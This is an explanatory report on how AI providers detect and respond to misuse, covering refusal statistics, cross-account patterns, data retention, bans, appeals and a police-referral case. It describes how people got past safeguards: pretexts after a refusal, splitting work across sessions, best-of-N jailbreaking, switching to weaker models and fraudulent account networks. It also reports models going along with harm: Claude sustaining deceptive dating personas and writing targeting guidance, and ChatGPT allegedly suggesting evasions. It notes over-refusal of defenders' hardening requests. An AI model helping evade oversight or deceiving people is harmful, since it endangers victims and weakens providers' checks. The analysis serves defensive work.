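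A deployer can measure precision on its own traffic by having people review a sample of flags. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 100 real cases, the system misses 10 among 999,500 unflagged exchanges, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of these to find one. Providers therefore have to estimate recall from red-teaming or their own test cases, which may not resemble what real attackers do.

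## Patterns across conversations and accounts

Scanning one exchange at a time misses what the same person does in other exchanges. A single refused question about stolen passwords could come from a thief, a novelist or a worried office manager. If the same person asks it five times in an afternoon and claims to be someone different each time, a thief becomes a much more likely explanation.

### How refusals add up

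A made-up example shows how quickly repeated refusals could become strong evidence. Suppose that someone is misusing 1 account in 10,000, and that the model refuses 40% of exchanges in misused accounts but only 1% in ordinary ones. A refusal is then 40 times as likely in a misused account, so each one multiplies the odds of misuse by 40:

odds of misuse after n refusals in a row = 40ⁿ ÷ 9,999

probability of misuse = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

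After one refusal, the odds of misuse are 40 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.4%. An investigator who reviewed an account after every first refusal would look at about 250 harmless accounts for each misused one. After three refusals in a row, the odds are 64,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 86%.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the refusals are independent, so that one refusal in an ordinary account doesn't make another more likely, but in practice it often does. A security teacher may regularly ask how attacks work, and a model that refuses one of these questions will probably refuse others like it. In the study of cyber defenders described earlier, models refused nearly 44% of requests for help with system hardening.

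Suppose 10 of the 10,000 accounts belong to such teachers, and the model refuses 40% of their exchanges too. The other harmless accounts have slightly fewer refusals than before, so the average for harmless accounts is still 1%.

| Refusals in a row | Probability of misuse if all ordinary users are alike | Probability of misuse with ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% |
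| 3 | 86% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 9% |

One refusal is as informative as before, but after three in a row the probability of misuse is now only 9%. Further refusals barely raise it, because the model refuses the teachers and the misuser equally often. With ten teachers for every misuser, the probability cannot exceed 1 in 11.

The 86% also applies only to three exchanges chosen in advance, such as an account's first three. A monitor that searches a long history for any run of three refusals will find some in ordinary accounts by chance. If every account had 100 exchanges, about 1 ordinary account in 10,000 would contain such a run, even if none belonged to teachers. Misused accounts are about as common, so only about half the accounts the monitor flagged would be misused.

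Counting refusals therefore works poorly by itself. A monitor can do better by comparing an account with its own past activity or with accounts used for similar work, and by looking at what the user does after a refusal.

### What users do after a refusal

Some users repeat a refused request under a new pretext. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a user with links to China who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security competition, and got useful help. The user went on to begin many other requests with the same claim, and got help with phishing and web shells (hidden programs for controlling a hacked server).

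Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same prompts would be harmless from a real contestant. The sequence of prompts is more informative than any one of them, although an honest contestant might also mention the competition only after a refusal, to clear up a misunderstanding. Repeated requests for help with phishing are harder to explain as part of a competition.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes similar retries. A user linked to China's police asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. Anthropic's safeguards were less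 effective when the developer split the work into innocent-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later sessions. A record of the earlier refusals would have been a reason to check those tasks more closely.

After a refusal, users can also take the subject to a weaker model. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The exchanges all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers that block such work on its stronger models. But the company doesn't describe any blocked attempts by this researcher, who moved from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 only after Anthropic had deprecated Sonnet 4.

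The Chinese AI company Zhipu is a clearer example. It tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable to improve its own models, and gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model. Anthropic says they switched expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

The useful signal is a refused subject that reappears on a weaker model soon afterwards. Changing models is ordinary in itself, since people choose smaller models to save money and Anthropic's API can retry a refused request on another Claude model, as described earlier.

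A provider can lose even that signal if the second model belongs to a competitor. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers built a fallback that used a rival's model for requests Claude would refuse. They later added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Once the fallback passed that test, Anthropic would have seen few refusals.

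Large batches of test requests are easier to notice. An AI lab that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign to collect training data.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone resubmits a prompt with small changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. If each variation had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 would work is about 39%. But the attacker would leave nearly 500 failures in the log, which makes this one of the easier attacks to see in an account's history.

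Researchers also send malicious prompts in batches. The study of selective refusals described earlier used 32,800 of them, and a provider that saw only the traffic might well have mistaken it for an attack.

### When an account isn't a person

These patterns are easiest to find when each account belongs to one person. In the made-up example, if someone spread three refusals over three accounts, each account would have only a 0.4% probability of misuse.

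Large operations spread their traffic much more thinly. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts shared the work equally, each sent fewer than six requests a day, which is too few for a per-account volume limit to catch.

Many people can also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A risk score for that account would average the behavior of all these customers. When someone uses a stolen access key, the history belongs mostly to the victim. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

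Investigators look for things that accounts have in common. In Anthropic's cases, these included a VPN exit point and proxies that other banned accounts had used. Reused text may also help, since some influence operations gave Claude almost the same standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) recommends analysing network data from services that pool accounts. A shared VPN is weak evidence by itself, because many innocent people use the same one, but it can help an investigator decide which histories to read together.

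### A study of 832 banned accounts

To find out what distinguishes the most dangerous accounts, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample wasn't random.

They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

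- the threat profile of the person or group
- the model's contribution to the harm they requested
- the observed or potential impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in one part makes the whole score zero. If someone used Claude to write working malware but investigators found no victim, the score could be zero. Adding the parts instead keeps the person's intent and the model's help in the score. The drawback is that the total only ranks how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

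Technical skill and the number of techniques were both poor guides to risk. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the full score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. This is probably because the model can supply skill that users lack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20.

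The best single marker was lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This result may be partly circular, because lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before testing how the two correlated, but they don't report a similar check for lateral movement. Checking only for lateral movement would also have missed 778 of the 832 accounts.

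A more basic limitation is that Anthropic had already caught every account in the study. The results can help rank known attackers, but they can't show how to tell attackers from ordinary users. That would require knowing how often lateral movement appears in harmless accounts, including those of professional security testers. In the made-up example, the study provides something like the 40% but not the 1%. The study also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid detection, so skill may matter more than the correlation suggests.

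The same limitation affects the trend over time. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

### The dating apps

In some cases, reading more exchanges wouldn't reveal the misuse. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake users on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. They produced about 2.36 million messages. Customers used up a quota by matching and messaging, and could refill it with coins bought in the app. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow customers on social media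 to make the apps seem authentic.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic concluded that the deception and the way the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange". Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled, so a refusal monitor would have found almost nothing. In a few exchanges, including some where a customer disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude still answered in character.

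Even with both sides of every conversation as input, an exchange classifier might not have detected whether customers knew they were talking to a machine. Comparing conversations would have revealed thousands of personas, but an honest companion app might have thousands too. The evidence of deception was in the studio's advertising and developer documents. The documents described a part of the app's interface that was active only while Apple or Google was reviewing the app. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for the hired workers and to make profile pictures, so no single AI company's logs covered the whole operation.

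### What providers have to store

A provider needs some record of earlier exchanges to find patterns over time, but how much depends on the pattern. A count of refusals for each account would be enough for the three-refusal calculation. To recognise a reworded version of a refused request, the provider needs the original text or at least a numerical representation of its meaning. Piecing together a task that was split into parts may require whole conversations from several accounts.

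Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then immediately discarding it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can stretch across many sessions and accounts. Since 9 June 2026, the company has by default kept prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. Business customers can still use other Claude models under their existing terms.

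By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. For consumer accounts, Anthropic instead removes a chat from its back-end storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, but if the user allows training on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years.

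These rules still expose some harmless users, because many flags are wrong. In the earlier example with 18% precision, more than four in five of the conversations reviewers opened would be harmless. Broader searches have the same problem. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

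A short retention period also limits detection. If someone made one attempt every six weeks, Anthropic would never have two of them in storage at once, unless the earlier one had been flagged and kept.

### Customers whose data isn't retained

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have obligations that make it hard to let a supplier keep their data. Many therefore use zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing them. Some people use it to hide misuse. The virologists' platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with that arrangement.

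Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to find patterns in such traffic without giving their own staff access to it. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological capabilities, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. As a temporary measure, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

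OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in OpenAI storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't read the content even when there is an alert. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it announced the system in August, so outsiders couldn't check its claims.

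An important difference between the two designs is who receives the flag. Sending it to the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim of a stolen key or the employer of someone misusing the model. It would help little with a customer like the virologists' platform, which would only learn that the monitor had noticed it. OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it, but unless the customer chooses to share the content, OpenAI has only a category and a severity level to judge whether a biology alert concerns a vaccine or a weapon.

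Neither company's announcement explains how the company would link accounts belonging to different customers when each customer controls its own records. If the hacktivist had stolen the keys from such customers, each customer would have had records of only a small part of the campaign.

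## From a flag to a decision: detection and enforcement

A monitor's flag is an estimate of what happened, and enforcement means choosing an action under a rule. A flag that justifies one action may be far too weak to justify another, and the choice depends on facts that the monitor may not have. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past violations among the factors the company considers.

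| | Detection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What probably happened? | What should the provider do about it? |
| Evidence | The exchange, and sometimes the account's history | The flag, its context, the rule and the likely effects of acting |
| Speed | Often fast enough to keep up with the model | Immediate for stopping an answer, slower for anything that needs human review |
| Cost of a mistake | Small until someone acts on it, apart from the loss of privacy if a reviewer reads the conversation | A lost answer, a lost account or a visit from the police |
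| Review | Tests against cases with known labels | Appeals, regulators and courts |

### What a refusal leaves undone

A refusal enforces the rules on one request, often before anyone at the provider knows about it. But unless a monitor records the refusal, the attempt goes undetected and the user can try again.

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company's investigators found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user described. OpenAI banned the account, as Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters. The refusal dealt with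 only one request, and the status reports were probably much better evidence of what the user was doing.

A blocked request also led Anthropic to the virologists' platform described in the last section. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every related exchange. But the work was to take place at a military research institute, and Anthropic investigated further. If it had stopped at the block, it might not have found the platform.

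### Responses within a conversation

The mildest response to a flag is to record it and do nothing else. Anthropic stores exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, so a reviewer can return to a flagged one later. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its reviewers may also dismiss a flag or give it a low priority. Recording suits weak evidence because a mistake reduces the user's privacy somewhat but doesn't interrupt their service.

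A guard can also advise the model. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) contrast this "soft gating" with the usual "hard gating", in which a guard's verdict replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, works in three steps:

1. It labels the user's prompt harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation.
2. If the prompt is harmless and raises no other concern, the system passes it to the model unchanged.
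3. Otherwise, the system adds the explanation to the front of the prompt, and the model answers under its own rules.

The "other concerns" are typing errors that might confuse the model and questions it can't honestly answer, such as a request for a live weather forecast. In one example, the user asks for creative writing that a strict guard would have refused. GuardAdvisor's explanation steers the model towards a romantic but non-explicit version, which its rules allow.

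The guard was overcautious after its first stage of training, when it correctly judged 98% of harmful prompts but only 69% of harmless ones. A second stage with more varied harmless prompts changed these figures to 86% and 95%. In that stage, when the researchers rewarded explanations for containing the right keywords, the guard could score well by labeling a prompt harmful and then explaining why it was harmless. So they had a language model check that the label and explanation agreed.

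GuardAdvisor is about as accurate on average as WildGuard (90.5% versus 90.4%), but it misses slightly more harmful prompts. It adds only about 3% to the average response time if 1% of prompts are harmful, and 8% to 10% if 10% are.

There is much less evidence that the advice prevents misuse. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without it. The advised answers won 63% of comparisons on prompts with typing errors and similar noise, and 69% on prompts that tested honesty. Both kinds of prompt are harmless, and the main experiments don't make this comparison for harmful ones. A model that has misread a disguised request might also disregard the advice. Advice therefore seems most useful for unclear requests, where a fixed refusal would often be a mistake, and when a scanner can still stop a bad answer. PLLuM's Guard, described in the first section, applies a similar idea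 to finished answers by prompting the model to repair them.

Stopping the answer is more severe, but a provider can still do it automatically because the user loses only one response. The production classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI work this way. Claude can also end a whole conversation. Sood (2026) explains in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic's usage policy now prohibits repeated, needless cruelty towards its models, and that ending the conversation is the main way of enforcing the rule. The wording Sood describes doesn't explicitly mention bans.

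A provider can also move the user to a less capable or more restricted model. The user still gets some help, so a mistaken flag does less harm than it would with a refusal. One example is Anthropic's option, described earlier, to retry a refused request on another Claude model. But a user who doesn't know about the switch may blame the model for a poor answer and never learn that there was a decision to challenge. After a backlash over this in June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026).

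### Responses to an account

A warning leaves the account open but tells its owner that the provider has noticed a problem. OpenAI lists warnings among its current enforcement actions. Anthropic explained in a 2025 help page, *Trust and safety warnings and appeals*, that it warned API customers when violations across their whole account passed a threshold. A business could therefore receive a warning for its own customers' actions.

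OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises recipients to check that only authorised people are using the account. This is sensible, since a warning may be the first sign that someone has stolen an access key. A warning also alerts a real attacker that the provider is watching, which is a good reason not to send one during an investigation.

Suspension removes access temporarily, and a ban removes it permanently. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that people who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through ChatGPT may receive a warning or a suspension, and that repeated violations may lead to a ban.

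The steps don't have to come in order. When OpenAI's reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several reasons for a ban, including repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location, so an account can be banned without producing any harmful output.

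### Why a ban needs stronger evidence

A simple calculation shows why a provider shouldn't use the same threshold for stopping an answer and banning an account. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and *M* the cost of not acting on a correct one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

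p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose that letting a harmful answer through is nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The provider should then stop any answer with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

A wrongful ban does far more harm, because someone may lose a tool they need for work. Suppose that harm is 200 units. Leaving a real misuser's account open might do 50 units of harm, since the scanner would still stop most of the harmful answers. The threshold for a ban is then 200 ÷ (200 + 50), or 80%.

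The earlier example of screening had 500 flags, of which 90 were right and 410 wrong, so a flag had an 18% chance of being correct. If each flag came from a different account, the total costs would be:

| Response | Act on every flag | Act on none |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | 410 × 1 = 410 | 90 × 9 = 810 |
| Ban the account | 410 × 200 = 82,000 | 90 × 50 = 4,500 |

An 18% chance of misuse is enough to justify stopping the answers, but banning every flagged account would do about 18 times as much harm as banning none.

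Human review is a better option. If it costs 2 units per flag, checking all 500 costs 1,000. Suppose the reviewers wrongly ban 4 harmless users, which costs 800, and miss 9 real cases, which costs 450. The total is 2,250, half the cost of banning nobody. OpenAI has a similar step, in which trained reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. Reviewers may also need to check whether someone else planted the instructions, since the account's owner could then be the victim.

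All of these values are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If we set the harm of a missed case at 5,000 units, perhaps because the user seemed close to making a weapon, the threshold for a ban would fall to about 4%. Even then, a temporary suspension during an urgent review might be better than a permanent ban, because it would cut off access just as quickly and a mistake would be easier to correct.

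### Mistaken bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is 3.3% of the appeals and about 0.1% of all bans. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 2.9% of the appeals.

Neither percentage is an error rate. In the second half of 2025, there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans. Some innocent people probably gave up or didn't know how to appeal, so the number of mistaken bans is probably higher than the 1,700 successful appeals. But many banned accounts may have belonged to networks of fake accounts, whose operators have little reason to appeal because they can open new ones. The figures also include bans for location and other breaches of the terms, so they are almost no help in estimating how often an output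 scanner causes a wrongful ban. To estimate that, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of bans that began with a scanner's flag, including those that nobody appealed.

Banned Claude users have to log in and fill out a form to appeal. Those on individual plans who were banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, which makes a mistaken ban somewhat less harmful. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service and reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. It "may" notify users of the details and reasons for a decision, so some may have to appeal without knowing what they are accused of. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, which may deter spam but could also discourage users who are unsure whether their complaint is strong enough.

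When an answer is stopped, the user can usually fix this by rewording the request and trying again. But a provider that gathers evidence over time could count the second attempt against a user who was wrongly refused. Reviewers should consider whether the first refusal was justified before they treat a retry as suspicious.

Outside checks on these decisions are limited. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers of online services to publish regular reports on their moderation, including complaints and the use of automated tools. OpenAI publishes such a report for its European business. These reports can show a sudden rise in bans or complaints, but judging whether a particular ban was fair requires seeing the conversation that led to it.

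### The toxin cases

Human reviewers can't always tell what a user intends. Anthropic describes two researchers, both banned in May 2026, whose work on toxins could have served medicine or weapons.

One used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then a system for generating and optimising similar molecules. The stated aim was to find medicines such as painkillers and antidepressants. But the atlas also covered molecules suited to causing paralysis, and some of the work drew on toxins under export controls because they could be used to incapacitate people.

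The other redesigned a range of toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, as intended. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Blocking such work would also block a good deal of drug research. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields like this one, a classifier can't reliably identify intent, so it can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm.

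This seems right, and a better classifier wouldn't necessarily change it. Two researchers could send identical prompts and receive identical answers when one wants to make a painkiller and the other a poison. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a scientist might also write that way to protect unpublished work. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers in its biology cases intended harm.

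Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer the service. Location is much easier to establish than intent, so this was a practical basis for a ban. But a researcher in a supported region could do the same work without breaking that rule.

### Verified access

Anthropic proposes to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It would check each user's identity and the institution they work for, and keep some record of what they do. It already has the Cyber Verification Program mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, the index of its help pages, also lists identity verification and security requirements for that programme.

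The main argument for verified access is that it adds evidence from outside the conversation. If a provider knows that a request comes from an established vaccine laboratory, it can allow work that it would refuse from an anonymous account, while keeping its classifiers strict for everyone else.

However, verifying who users are doesn't show what they intend to do. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and some had the support of a state programme. Anthropic also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have answered every question on an application honestly without revealing what the programme was for.

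The person using an account may also not be the person who opened it. One customer of the reseller described in the last section used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Checking the reseller's identity wouldn't have identified that customer. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. These cases show that some people will work hard to get around a strict verification programme, and a verified account would be especially valuable to steal or borrow. They don't show that such a programme would fail, because these accounts weren't verified.

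Verified access could also exclude legitimate users. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may find it harder than a large university to prove their credentials. The provider would decide who counts as a legitimate scientist while having a commercial interest in selling the service. Rejected applicants would need an explanation and a way to appeal, as banned users do.

Even with these problems, checking users seems better than expecting a classifier to infer their purpose from the text. But a provider would still need to monitor verified accounts for signs that someone else was using them or that the work had moved beyond what the institution had described.

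### Referral to the police

Referral to the authorities is the most severe response, and the provider can't reverse its effects. The law gives providers little choice about reporting child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Planned violence is harder to judge because the company has to predict whether someone will act. *Trust & transparency* gives no count of referrals for violence.

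The best-known case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the system scans for misuse, including possible efforts to further violence. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself.

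O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decisions in a letter to the Canadian government. After the automated flag, human reviewers had to decide whether the account had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that staff had considered a referral. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI was cautious because an unexpected police visit can cause distress.

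British Columbia gives a more damaging account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, management overruled reviewers who had recognised the danger; otherwise, the problem may have been the company's threshold, which the reviewers may have applied correctly.

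In either case, the scanner worked. It flagged the account almost eight months before the attack, and a person looked at it. A more sensitive scanner wouldn't have changed the decision that followed.

The ban didn't end the attacker's use of ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but found her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) cites an earlier Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had allegedly suggested ways to avoid safety restrictions after the ban. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to monitor, since any new account starts without the old one's history.

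OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referral. The company can now identify a possible imminent risk without the user having discussed the target, means and timing of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the original account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

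O'Leary wrote in the letter, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". The company may therefore have had a more flexible standard before the attack, while the banned account was still in its records, but O'Leary doesn't say whether it did. Whenever a provider lowers its threshold for referral, it would make sense to recheck serious cases it had closed under the old one.

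Lowering the threshold will probably catch more real threats but also send the police to more people who pose none. People write about violence in fiction, in anger and in distress, and most of them never attack anyone. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has struck a reasonable balance without figures for referrals and their outcomes. It is also impossible to assess the province's claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack without knowing what the police would have learned and what they could have done.

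OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The Next Web (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the new criteria were voluntary and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. OpenAI could therefore change the criteria again on its own.

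Outsiders also had no access to the conversations for months. OpenAI refused to give them to the province, and in October it asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for related documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early December, a US judge ordered the company to make the conversations public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Their release would let outsiders compare what the attacker wrote with the standard OpenAI says it applied in June 2025.
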